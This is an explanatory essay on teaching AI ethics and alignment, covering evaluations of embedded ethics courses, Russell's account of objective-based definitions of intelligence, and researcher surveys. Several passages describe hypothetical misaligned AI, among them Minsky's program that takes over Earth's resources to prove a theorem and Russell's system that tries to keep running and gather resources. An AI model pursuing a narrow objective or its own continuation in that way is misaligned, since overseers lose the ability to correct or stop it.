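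Students at Harvard mostly loved the guest lectures. But one wrote in the official evaluation that the course's main problem was taking industry work on safety "as gospel", and asked for more time to challenge the speakers. The same student thought that putting almost every class on YouTube had discouraged controversial discussion. A commenter on the teaching assistant's post worried that such courses would dismiss the dangers of AI that improves itself, which OpenAI has said it wants to develop. Barak spent a week on that subject, but the schedule doesn't show how critical the discussion was.

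### Whether separate courses make fairness and safety rivals

If one course is called "AI safety" and another "responsible AI", students may conclude that they have to choose between them. The Toronto instructor explained the division by saying that most present harms, including unfair decisions and loss of privacy, come directly from what people designed a system to do, while more general and autonomous systems could cause harm that nobody thought to check for. That is a sensible way to limit a course, but the healthcare model doesn't fit it well, because its unfairness came from a badly chosen target.

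Fairness courses can be just as specialised. In Boston University's *CS 391B* (2025), advanced undergraduates use mathematics to study privacy, fairness, feedback loops and strategic behaviour in machine learning. A lecturer could use much of the same mathematics to explain why a system exploits a badly chosen reward.

Studying safety needn't make students less interested in fairness, or vice versa. One student came to the Harvard course interested in algorithmic bias, privacy and the environment, and said afterwards that the course had clarified how technical safety research relates to those concerns.

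## Whether ethics teaching changes students

Embedded ethics puts a short ethics unit inside the technical courses students already take, in order to reach those who would never choose a separate course on safety or fairness. Studies at several universities found that students were more interested in ethics, or more confident about it, soon after such a unit. There is less evidence that students get better at spotting ethical problems, and very little about what they later do at work.

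### How embedded ethics works

Harvard's programme grew out of two elective courses, one on privacy and one on the design of intelligent systems. Grosz, Grant and colleagues recall in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) that the instructors noticed even students who cared about ethics quickly stopped thinking about it once absorbed in a technical task. The instructors wanted students to think about ethics out of habit, and doubted that a single course could do this.

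A philosopher, usually an advanced PhD student or a postdoctoral fellow, joins the teaching staff of a computer science course. The philosopher and the professor pick a topic from the course that raises an ethical problem. The philosopher teaches one or two class sessions on it and sets an assignment. Grosz and colleagues want the professor to attend and the assignment to count towards the grade, even if only a little. Fourteen courses took part between spring 2017 and spring 2018, on subjects from programming languages to robots.

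Most of the class time can go to discussion. In a lesson plan from Embedded EthiCS (2023), the philosopher talks for 15 minutes, small groups spend 20 minutes on a case about social media design, and the whole class discusses it for 35. The last five minutes are for wrapping up and explaining the homework.

The unit for Harvard's introductory machine learning course was about discrimination. The philosopher described a hiring procedure that made good business sense but whose results correlated with applicants' race, partly because of past injustice. Students judged the case by two theories. Under the first, discrimination means treating people differently because of a category such as race, so a procedure that ignores race may be acceptable. Under the second, it means keeping a disadvantaged group at a disadvantage, which a procedure can do without using race.

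The class then used the two theories to discuss why fairness criteria conflict, with COMPAS as the example. For homework, students designed a hiring algorithm that would reduce the gap between groups and benefit the labour market, and defended their choices. They had to decide what the algorithm should aim for, a task close to the problem of a misspecified objective, although the unit was about discrimination.

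In every course, more than 80% of the students who answered a survey after the session found the session interesting. In all but two courses, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. The students liked the sessions, but they may have been just as interested in ethics beforehand.

### How scores can rise without any effect of teaching

Surveying students before and after a unit can still mislead if some of them skip the second survey. Suppose a class has 50 students who are keen on ethics and would score 34 out of 42 on a questionnaire about it, and 50 who are indifferent and would score 22. All 100 fill it out in the first week, and the average is 28. In the last week, all the keen students but only 10 of the indifferent ones fill it out, and the average rises to 32, although nobody has changed their mind.

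Researchers can avoid this error by using only students who answered both times and comparing each student's two scores. Scores might still change for reasons other than the unit, such as a facial recognition scandal during the term or students guessing which answers the lecturer hopes for. Comparing the class with a similar one that did not take the unit helps to rule out the effect of the scandal. If scores rise by 4 points in the class with the unit and by 3 in the other, the unit probably accounts for only 1 point.

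A before-and-after survey can also miss a real effect. Barkhuff and colleagues cite research in which engineering students' concern for public welfare declined during their degrees. If concern would otherwise have fallen, an ethics unit that keeps it level has worked, but the survey will show no change.

In fall 2021, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues at Northeastern University taught values analysis units of up to two sessions in five computing courses, including one on AI and one on machine learning. They registered their predictions in advance and surveyed students, who rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* reports usable pairs of answers from 189 of 416 students.

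| Statement, paraphrased | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral side of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally acceptable | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before I came here, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

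The last statement is about the past, so an ethics unit should not change students' answers to it. Yet agreement with it rose by 0.08, as much as for the second statement and slightly more than for the fourth. When Kopec and colleagues compared each change with this one, only the changes in the first and third statements were still statistically significant. Agreement with some statements also could not rise much. Before the unit, 64% of students already gave the highest possible answer to the second.

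On average, students agreed that the unit had made them better at noticing ethical implications (4.13) but disagreed that it had improved their programming (2.58), so they weren't simply agreeing with every statement. The final survey closed within two weeks of the last session, so whether the effect lasted is unknown.

Northeastern did this without a doctoral programme in philosophy. Two permanent lecturers ran all the units, which took the equivalent of one course of their teaching that semester. This makes the approach more realistic for colleges that couldn't copy Harvard's.

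### Interest and confidence

A University of Toronto study by Diane Horton and colleagues provides some of the best evidence on interest and confidence because it used a comparison group. In early 2021 they added two units on COVID-19 contact tracing to an introductory computer science course. Each student had to argue for an assigned point of view, such as that of a health professional or someone who put privacy first. The comparison group was students in a different introductory course that had no ethics units.

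Both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them, for a maximum score of 42. Somerset, in *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, gives the averages:

| Group | Students | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two ethics units | 217 | 28.14 | 32.39 |
| No ethics units | 624 | 27.87 | 28.21 |

The first group gained 4.25 points and the second 0.34. The difference of 3.91 points is about 0.6 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much students' scores vary), or two-thirds of a point per question, which is substantial for two units.

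However, the researchers did not assign students to the two courses at random. Women made up 38% of the comparison group but only 24% of the group with ethics units, and first-generation university students made up 15% of the comparison group but only 6% of the ethics group. The similar starting scores make it less likely that these differences explain the result, but students in one course might still have responded differently from those in the other. The scores are also self-reported, so they can't show whether students' confidence was justified.

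In 2023 the Toronto researchers reported on students who had ethics units in several courses. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), students again benefited from a first unit, but extra units in the same semester did not increase their confidence further. Scores fell between semesters, and later units raised them again.

Grosz and colleagues at Harvard expected units across many courses to have a "compounding effect", but the Toronto scores look more like a level that students need help to maintain. The Toronto team concluded that a few units spread over a degree may be enough to sustain positive attitudes, according to the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*. Repeated units could still build skills that a questionnaire about interest and confidence would miss.

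### Spotting a problem

A graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder came closer to testing skill. In spring 2024, students discussed ethics alongside the technical work in four homework assignments and a team project. In one assignment, they predicted people's employability from their voices and bodily signals during job interviews, then discussed the use of such systems in hiring. For the project, they built a system to detect depression from speech, checked it for bias and privacy leaks, and tried ways to reduce the bias.

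In *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari (2025) surveyed a class in its first and last weeks. Of 86 students, 38 answered the first survey, 66 answered the second and 33 answered both. The study had no comparison group.

Students first rated 28 statements, such as whether humans should have the last word over an AI system's decisions. The researchers grouped the ratings into four scores, none of which changed significantly. The score for the importance of ethical design had little room to rise, because it started at an average of about 2.5 out of 3.

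The students also wrote about three cases. In one, a company uses an algorithm to rank job applicants by their CVs and interviews only the top ten. The researchers scored how deeply each essay discussed themes such as privacy and human oversight, from 0 (no mention) to 3 (complex analysis). Average depth rose from 1.40 to 1.60, roughly equivalent to one in five of the themes a student raised going from a passing mention to a proper description. The number of themes hardly changed.

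Differences in who answered the two surveys don't explain this gain, because the 33 students who answered both improved by slightly more, 0.29. But those students had also spent a semester studying machine learning and had seen the same questions before, either of which could have raised their scores. Jayapal and colleagues couldn't tell whether any students had used AI tools to write their essays. Ethical reasoning was also hard to grade, even with a written scale. Graders agreed only about half the time on how deeply the essays discussed fairness, so the researchers had to leave fairness out of the main analysis, although the course included a lecture on it.

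The students' attitude scores had almost no correlation with the depth of their essays. A student can agree strongly that ethics matters and still write a shallow analysis of a hiring algorithm, so studies that measure students' interest in ethics are poor evidence of their skill.

*Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) studied a full course on technology ethics at Princeton. After the spring 2023 semester, it compared 67 of the course's 132 students with 315 other students at the university who had similar interests and majors. Students imagined developing products such as facial recognition software. Only some of the product descriptions spelled out the ethical concerns.

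| Average rating | Ethics course | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case raises moral issues | 5.77 | 5.20 |
| I would consider society's goals | 5.72 | 5.36 |
| I would consider my organisation's goals | 4.74 | 5.13 |
| The long-term consequences are predictable | 3.49 | 4.10 |
| I would look for more information first | 6.13 | 5.72 |

Students from the course saw more moral issues and used more ethical terms when they described in their own words what a developer should consider. They were no more confident about their decisions, though someone who has learned how unpredictable a product's effects are may have good reason to hesitate.

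Foster-Hanson and colleagues do not conclude that the course caused these differences. Students chose both to take the course and to join the study. The researchers had planned to compare scores from before and after the course, but only 33 of its students completed both surveys. The researchers also found no clear sign that the course helped students anticipate harms that nobody had pointed out to them, which is the skill a developer would need most.

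*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) found much larger gains among people who took part in group role-play and discussion with AI agents. Their awareness of ethical issues rose by 1.43 standard deviations and their reasoning about consequences by 1.28, both more than twice the Toronto effect, though the scales differ. The agents may have caused only part of these gains, because these were before-and-after comparisons and one participant said that just having the chance to discuss ethics had raised their awareness.

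### What people later do at work

In a study published in 2024, Horton and colleagues followed Toronto students into industrial and research placements. They looked at whether ethics units had led students to learn more on their own, helped them recognise ethical issues at work and, by the students' own account, helped them deal with those issues. The results suggested that the units could have these effects, though the team called for further assessment. This is a better test than a survey in the last week of class, but students may credit an ethics unit with helping them at work simply because they remember it fondly.

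For *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 Americans with some education in computer science, just over half of them current undergraduates. Those who had taken a course on computing ethics or professionalism felt better able to handle ethical issues and were more confident that workplaces would respond to concerns. They also agreed slightly more with statements such as "Datasets that are large enough can overcome any bias in collection."

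That last result should worry instructors. The healthcare model predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, so more data of the same kind would only have made it better at predicting costs. The survey can't show that ethics courses cause this faith in technical solutions, since people who already had it may have been more likely to take one.

Padiyath and colleagues also asked people with industry experience whether they had noticed an ethical concern at work and done anything about it, such as talking to a manager or refusing to work on a project. Among the 132 people included in this analysis, those who felt more capable were more likely to say they had acted. The researchers tested the link between taking a course and feeling capable separately from the link between feeling capable and acting, and did not report whether people who had taken a course acted more often. They acknowledge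 that acting on a concern may also make people feel more capable.

Abdalla and colleagues used the job search as an early test of students' values. They surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from universities that required some ethics teaching. Respondents ranked six listed considerations by how much they mattered in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01.

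About 65% of respondents had applied to at least one of five large technology companies. If a company they had applied to was linked to a practice they had said concerned them, such as invading people's privacy, the survey gave examples and asked for a response. Only 55% of these people said they were now less likely to apply there. Others mentioned the pay, the prestige or how badly they needed a job, or argued that someone else would do the work anyway.

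These answers do not show that ethics teaching failed. The survey had no comparison group of people who had never studied ethics, who might have ranked it even lower. Ranking also forces a choice, so something can come last and still matter. A graduate who joins a large company may later object to an unfair system there. The results do suggest that recognising an ethical problem is often not enough to change a person's decision when they need the income.

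Abdalla and colleagues also cite psychologists who argue that people usually act unethically because they stop seeing a decision as a moral one, rather than because they lack education. If so, students may need practice with choices they will face themselves. Only one of the ethics syllabi from the six universities with the most respondents clearly treated students as future workers with responsibilities of their own.

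### Few tests of skill or behaviour

Most published evaluations don't measure behaviour. Brown, Xie and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 years of research on teaching ethics in computing. Of the papers they examined, 69% evaluated the teaching, mostly with students' own reports, course evaluations and instructors' reflections. Tests of what students could do were rare.

There is even less research on teaching AI ethics. For *AI ethics education*, Wiese, Patil and colleagues searched for work published between 2018 and January 2023 and found 2,668 records. Only 25 papers had data on an attempt to teach AI ethics, and many of those were about schoolchildren. The reviewers also found that researchers mostly assessed students to evaluate the teaching, and seldom to give students feedback that would help them learn.

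Toronto's 2022 study and Princeton's had comparison groups, but the Harvard, Northeastern and Colorado studies did not. None of the studies cited here assigned students to ethics teaching at random. A department could do so without depriving anyone of the teaching. If an AI course has several sections, some could be chosen at random to have an ethics unit in the third week, and the others could have it in the tenth. Researchers could then test all the students between those weeks.

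Such trials would also help settle whether embedding ethics in existing courses is the right approach. A meta-analysis listed in InterNICHE's *Studies Database* combined 26 evaluations of ethics programmes and found modest effects overall. The more successful programmes used cases and were taught as seminars separate from the normal curriculum. That counts against Harvard's approach of embedding, though seminars may do better because they last longer. The results also depended on what researchers measured.

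### No test of understanding alignment

None of the studies cited here tested whether students understood alignment or misspecified objectives. Colorado's questionnaire asked whether humans should control AI systems, which is a question about values. Princeton's course covered long-term threats from AI and the difficulty of getting robots to follow rules, but its survey asked only general questions about moral issues and decisions.

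A direct test would not be hard to write. Students could read a description of the clinic's scheduling software, including its objective of minimising the average wait, then predict how it will affect patients who need long appointments, explain why, and propose a better objective. A marker could check whether they trace the problem to the objective and whether they notice that their own version might also leave something out. A student who answers only that the software "might be biased" has recognised that some patients could lose out but has not identified the cause.

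## Whether defining intelligence by objectives hid the alignment problem

AI researchers and their students rarely questioned a system's objective. Russell argues that this is because the field defined intelligence as success at reaching an objective, and so left the choice of objective to others. The historical record supports part of this explanation. Machine learning papers do tend to take their objectives as given. But many AI textbooks defined the field without mentioning objectives, and one of the clearest early warnings about the alignment problem came from a mathematician who thought in terms of purposes and control. There is no good evidence yet on whether the definition changed what anyone believed.

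### Russell's argument

In *Human Compatible*, Russell reduces the history of AI to one mantra, "The more intelligent the better." He thinks the mantra is a mistake because of what the field meant by intelligence. His argument has three steps:

1. AI researchers judged machines by how well they achieved objectives that people supplied.
2. The science was therefore about how to achieve an objective, and choosing one was no part of it.
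3. Any machine that achieved its objective better looked like progress.

Russell states the first explicitly: "we feed objectives into them, and off they go". His complaint that the field has the wrong definition of success implies the other two.

He traces the idea back to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and not ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few reasonable conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that a person who prefers sausage pizza to plain, and plain to pineapple, must prefer sausage to pineapple. The conditions restrict how preferences fit together but not what they are for, so someone who wants only to relieve suffering and someone who wants only paperclips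 can both satisfy them.

The other fields that Russell accuses of the same flaw each leave a different decision to someone else.

| Field | What it optimises | What someone must decide first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control theory | A cost, usually for departing from the desired behaviour | Which behaviour is desired |
| Economics | People's utility, a group's welfare or a company's profit | Whose welfare counts, and how much |
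| Operations research | The expected sum of rewards over time | What earns a reward |
| Statistics | The expected loss from errors in prediction | How bad each kind of error is |

Once someone has chosen a target for blood sugar and a penalty for missing it, engineers can use control theory to find a good dose for an insulin pump to deliver. Operations research grew in a similar way. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, recount that linear programming, one of its basic methods, became prominent in the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, for plans ranging from wood production to the allocation of air forces.

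Economics fits Russell's argument less well than the other fields do. Economists treat a person's utility as hidden and infer it from choices, and they have long studied how to combine many people's utilities into one measure of welfare. A field can therefore optimise given objectives and still study where they come from. If AI researchers didn't study where objectives come from, the framework alone can't explain why.

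### What AI textbooks said intelligence was

Russell's own textbook seems to contradict his claim that the definition has applied to machines "From the very beginnings of AI". In their 2003 edition, Russell and Norvig sorted definitions of AI from eight textbooks into four approaches, with two definitions for each.

| Approach | Years of the textbooks | One of the definitions, paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- |
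| Thinking like humans | 1978, 1985 | Automating activities that people associate with thinking |
| Thinking rationally | 1985, 1992 | Studying mental faculties through computational models |
| Acting like humans | 1990, 1991 | Making computers do things that people currently do better |
| Acting rationally | 1998, 1998 | Designing intelligent agents |

None of the eight definitions mentions objectives. Only the two about acting rationally come close to Russell's version, and both appeared after the first edition of his textbook. Russell and Norvig add that researchers had followed all four approaches, and a heading in their history of the field dates the emergence of intelligent agents from 1995. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field officially began, proposed to describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

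Russell could reply that practice matters more than definitions. A chess program is built to win, however its author defines intelligence. Russell also counts goals written as logical statements, which includes programs that prove theorems. But a definition this broad covers almost any software with a task, so it can't explain why AI researchers in particular missed the alignment problem.

This explanation also fits some symbolic AI badly. The expert systems of the 1980s applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists, such as which diseases to consider when a patient has a fever and a stiff neck. These systems typically had no score to maximise, and if one gave bad advice, its developers would look for a missing or faulty rule. Yet Russell recalls that researchers in those years gave little or no thought to what would happen if they succeeded, so something besides optimisation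 must have contributed to the neglect.

An obvious possible reason researchers overlooked the alignment problem is that their machines were weak. Russell says both early AI booms ended because the machines "just weren't smart enough". His course at Berkeley had 25 students in 1990 and more than 900 by the time he wrote the book. He also accuses some colleagues of denying that AI could ever reach its long-term goals. People who expect superhuman AI never to arrive have no reason to worry about its objective, however they define intelligence.

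### Objectives in exercises and research papers

The evidence is better for Russell's claim that people in the field take the objective as given. In a typical exercise on search, students are given a map, a starting point and a destination, and must find the shortest route. They get no marks for pointing out that the shortest route may not be the best one, for example because it runs past a school. In the 2003 edition, Russell and Norvig gave about two pages to "Formulating problems" in a chapter of some 30 pages about solving them.

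Machine learning exercises usually come with a loss function, and the choice of loss can matter a lot. Suppose a clinic's software must book the same length of time for every appointment. Of five past appointments, four took 10 minutes and one took 60.

| Time booked | Sum of the errors | Sum of the squared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 2,500 |
| 20 minutes | 80 | 2,000 |

Software that minimises absolute error will book 10 minutes, the median, and a complicated 60-minute case will overrun by 50. Minimising squared error instead leads it to book 20 minutes, the mean, which leaves doctors idle after most appointments. Which is better depends on how much the clinic minds idle doctors compared with long delays. A student who is told to minimise squared error never has to consider that trade-off. Laufer and colleagues point out that developers sometimes choose a loss only because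 it is easy to compute.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) suggests that researchers have the same habit. The team took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, sentence by sentence, and noted every quality that the paper presented as desirable. They found performance in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89% and efficiency in 84%, but no mention of autonomy or justice in any of them.

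Birhane and colleagues also looked at how each paper justified its project. Of the 100 papers, 68% mentioned no societal need, and only 4% rigorously explained how the work would meet one. Most used existing datasets and used words such as "progress" and "improvement" to mean higher accuracy. Accuracy was almost always an average that weighted each example equally, which can disadvantage groups with few examples in the data, and no paper discussed this choice. Only two papers mentioned that the work might do harm.

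This is close to what Russell describes, where the score is set in advance and a higher score counts as success. But it is indirect evidence about alignment. Researchers may leave worries that they discuss with colleagues out of an eight-page paper, and the most cited papers may differ from the rest. The sample also ends in 2019, so it provides little evidence about the field since then.

The study doesn't link these habits to a definition of intelligence, and a larger study gives some reason to doubt the link. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) used word lists to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisation and novelty. But researchers in computer architecture and operating systems, which don't depend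 on a definition of intelligence, also stressed performance, along with efficiency. Word lists are crude, and Birhane and colleagues found that automatic methods favour values that are easy to spot. But performance is easy to spot in any field, so the comparison is probably sound.

Competition may explain more of the neglect of alignment than definitions of intelligence do. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a feedback loop in which the emphasis on performance measures leads later research to emphasise them too. Researchers who have to beat earlier results on the same test have little reason to question it. Companies may have added to this. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of papers with corporate ties, through funding or authors, nearly doubled between the two periods, to 79%.

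### Wiener's factory and Minsky's theorem

The framework does not seem to have made the problem invisible, since Norbert Wiener wrote about machines in terms of the purposes people give them and still noticed it. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes two cases that would fit easily into a current course on alignment.

One example is a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. It may make so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier. The other is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war the country does not survive.

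Wiener worried mainly about the speed of machines. His argument did not depend on their being cleverer than people, though he knew of a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. A machine may act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to stop it in time. That condition is part of his now famous sentence, but Russell leaves most of it out when he quotes him. Wiener also ended the sentence better, writing that the purpose should be the one people really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it."

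Norbert Wiener also worried about intelligence, writing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." People want a machine clever enough to help them and obedient enough to be safe, which he compared to what slaveholders had wanted from slaves.

Wiener's 1960 paper appeared in the prominent journal *Science*, though Russell calls it little known. Wiener also wrote about the subject repeatedly. In 1949 he wrote, in a passage that Vice quotes, that giving a learning machine any independence also makes it possible for the machine to defy people's wishes. His 1964 book on the subject won a National Book Award after his death, according to Brain Pickings. AI researchers therefore had plenty of chances to read the warning. Most did not act on it, which is compatible with Russell's thesis but also with the simpler explanation that the machines of 1964 couldn't do much.

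Marvin Minsky, unlike Wiener, worked in AI itself. His example is a program that takes over the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematicians do want the proof, unlike the bottle factory's owner, who never wanted that many bottles. The problem is that the objective leaves out everything else they want. More computers help with almost any hard problem, so taking them would serve the program's objective. Russell and Norvig's 2010 edition reports the example second-hand, so the example is weaker evidence than Wiener's paper for what AI researchers understood in the early decades.

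### Whether optimisation made the problem easier to see

Wiener's examples suggest almost the opposite of Russell's thesis. Once someone writes an objective down, other people can read it and ask what is missing. The clinic's managers might write any of these:

- Minimise the average wait.
- Minimise the average wait, but let nobody wait more than 30 days.
- Minimise the average wait, counting each day of an urgent patient's wait five times.

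A doctor can compare the three and say who would lose under each, which would be much harder with 500 rules collected from receptionists. Laufer and colleagues use this vocabulary to criticise optimisation from within. They explain that designers can leave a value out, treat it as a limit when it should be part of the objective, or treat it as part of the objective when it should be a limit.

Russell keeps most of the framework too. His proposed definition of a beneficial machine differs from his definition of an intelligent one mainly by replacing "their objectives" with "our objectives". Assistance games and the proofs about the off switch also need a utility function, even though the machine isn't given it.

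This is a good argument against the claim that the framework hides the alignment problem, but a weaker one against the claim that teaching hides it. If instructors always supply the objective, students who know the vocabulary still get no practice in asking what the objective leaves out.

### When a system learns something else

Other critics think the written objective gets too much attention. They argue that many failures come from what a system learns in training, which can differ from what its designers rewarded. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 post on reinforcement learning by the AI researcher Alex Turner, is the best-known version of this argument.

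A common training rule shows what he means. After a system takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the rule changes the system's parameters θ by

α × R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning, and the last part is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Suppose a robot is equally likely to turn left or right at a junction. It turns right, finds a pizza and gets a reward of 1. With α at 0.5 and one adjustable number for each direction, the chance that it turns right next time rises from 50% to about 62%.

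Reward changes the robot's habits, but the learning rule doesn't require the robot to represent the reward or have it as a goal. If the pizza was always on the right during training, the robot may have learned to look for pizza or simply to turn right. Both habits earn full reward until someone puts the pizza on the left. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The designers' objective was fine in this case, so a better one would not have helped.

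Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. He argues there is no good reason to expect training to produce one. In 2023 he added a note that limits the argument to certain training methods, including PPO, which developers have often used to train language models on human feedback. The argument doesn't cover a chess program that searches ahead for the positions with the highest score, because that program does pursue the score its designers gave it.

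*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between a measure of success that someone applies from outside and the target that a system itself works towards. Textbook definitions of intelligence can blur the two, because they refer to a machine achieving "its" objectives without specifying which kind. If the definition hid anything, it may have been this distinction. Russell recognises the distinction in animals, describing a species of sloth that seems addicted to a Valium-like substance in the leaves it eats and may be dying out as a result. Evolution favoured animals that reproduce, but the sloth apparently pursues the leaves. *Two notions of a goal* treats the comparison with evolution as unhelpful for its own argument, since people are born with few specific goals and learn most of them from feedback.

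Turner partly agrees with Russell. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called objective maximisation an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing aligned systems, because a system that ranks every outcome it could bring about takes such a sweeping view of the world. But he also rejects the usual remedy, in which developers express what people want in a loss function, train the system on it, and get the system to care only about that. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), from Russell's research centre, CHAI, summarises his case that each of these three parts is either needlessly difficult or rests on an unnecessary assumption.

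Some present failures come from the objectives designers choose, and others from what systems learn. The healthcare model that predicted patients' costs, for example, failed because of the target its designers chose. Students need to recognise both kinds of failure, and a textbook that corrected only its account of objectives would not prepare them for failures in what systems learn.

### Whose objective it is

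A third criticism is political. In the clinic example, Russell's approach would have the software learn what people want. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, who wrote *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), would ask which people's wants it should learn, and who decided that the software should schedule appointments at all.

Dobbe and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about values from indeterminacy. Scheduling software may lack data on whether a patient prefers mornings, but the question has an answer, which the software can get by observing the patient's choices or asking. But suppose the managers want short average waits, the doctors want time for complicated cases, and the patients disagree with each other. There may be no correct trade-off for the software to discover. The people involved have to decide on one, and more data about their behaviour won't settle it. Dobbe and colleagues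 borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's term "hard choices" for decisions between options that matter about equally but in such different ways that neither is better.

They use this distinction to criticize Russell's three principles, which make human behaviour the ultimate source of information about human preferences. They argue that behaviour may be hard to observe, or that observing it may require surveillance people object to. They also argue that values such as safety emerge from the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules, so a program can't simply learn them from individuals. They want developers to give everyone affected a way to object during design and afterwards, and to keep the option of not building the system.

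Optimisation makes such choices easy to overlook. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a model that sets the size of a regulatory fine. In the model, a single decision-maker chooses one number, though in reality the fine may result from hearings, negotiations and bureaucratic procedure. The model also leaves out the question of who should be in charge.

The argument has limits. The clinic's software needs an objective even if people still disagree after the consultation, and whoever writes it may write it badly, so a fairly chosen objective can have the same gap as the one in Wiener's factory. Preference learning could also help with the many questions that do have answers, such as which patients prefer mornings. Still, treating the objective as given hid more than the chance that it was wrong. Dobbe and colleagues point out that it also hid who chose the objective, which Russell's history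 leaves out.

### What would show that a definition caused a belief

The dates of Russell and Norvig's editions are weak evidence that defining intelligence by objectives hid the alignment problem. Their first three editions assumed a given objective, the fourth dropped the assumption, and concern about alignment grew over the same period. But deep learning and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also arrived in those years, and either could have changed researchers' minds regardless of the textbook.

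The order of events also doesn't fit the theory. Russell had changed his mind by 2013 and his textbook followed in 2020, so in his case the belief changed the definition. The early editions are a poor test of the theory anyway, because they included warnings about badly chosen performance measures in the same pages where students learned to use such measures.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the definition. Researchers would randomly assign 400 students starting an AI course to two versions of the first chapter that differ only in how they define intelligence. One version would define it as achieving given objectives, and the other as doing what people can do. Neither would mention that an objective might be wrong. After six weeks of identical lessons, all the students would read about the clinic's scheduler and explain what they would change.

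If 110 of the 200 students who read the second version question the objective, but only 80 of the 200 who read the first do, the gap is 15 percentage points. That is about three times the standard error of 5 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers would then need to repeat the test a year later, since the effect of a definition read in the first week may fade by then. They could also add a third group that reads the first definition with a warning about bad objectives. If the warning closed the gap, instructors would have a simple remedy that didn't require a new theory of intelligence.

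Researchers could run a weaker test by comparing students just before and after their departments switched to the fourth edition. The departments would need to have switched in different years and for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as a university-wide book contract. The test still couldn't isolate the effect of the definition, because the fourth edition also added explicit warnings and new chapters.

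Even a clear result from the experiment would apply to students who grew up with chatbots and news stories about AI risk, while Russell's claim is about researchers who trained decades earlier. The best evidence about those researchers would be the reasons they gave at the time. Letters, referee reports and lecture notes may show how they answered when someone raised Wiener's problem. If they replied that choosing the purpose was the customer's job, Russell is probably right about them, but if they mostly replied that such machines were a century away, the definition probably did little to hide the problem from them.

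## What surveys of AI researchers show about the alignment problem

In 2016, 39% of the AI researchers who answered a survey question about Russell's argument said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. That share rose to 58% in 2022 and was 54% in 2023. The new first chapter in the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook can't explain much of the rise, because most of the later respondents had probably started research before that edition came out. None of the surveys cited here recorded which textbook or course respondents had used.

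### The question and the answers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the survey with academic collaborators. Every round has included the same passage, which Russell published in 2014. Its two premises are that an AI system's utility function may not match human values, and that a capable system will try to keep running and acquire resources to finish its task. Russell writes that if the objective depends on only some of the variables, the system will often push the others to extremes, so "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." The clinic's scheduler, for example, might keep doctors at work until midnight if its objective leaves out overtime.

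Respondents then rate how important the problem is, how hard it is and how valuable it is to work on today. The wording is identical in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and in its reports on the next two surveys, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2016 percentages come from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

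Everyone invited had recently published at a leading venue. The first two surveys covered NeurIPS and ICML, the main machine learning conferences, and the third added three more conferences and a journal.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | About 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Not a real problem, or not important | 30% | 18% | 14% |
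| Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| More valuable to work on today than other problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Less valuable to work on today | 63% | 40% | 30% |
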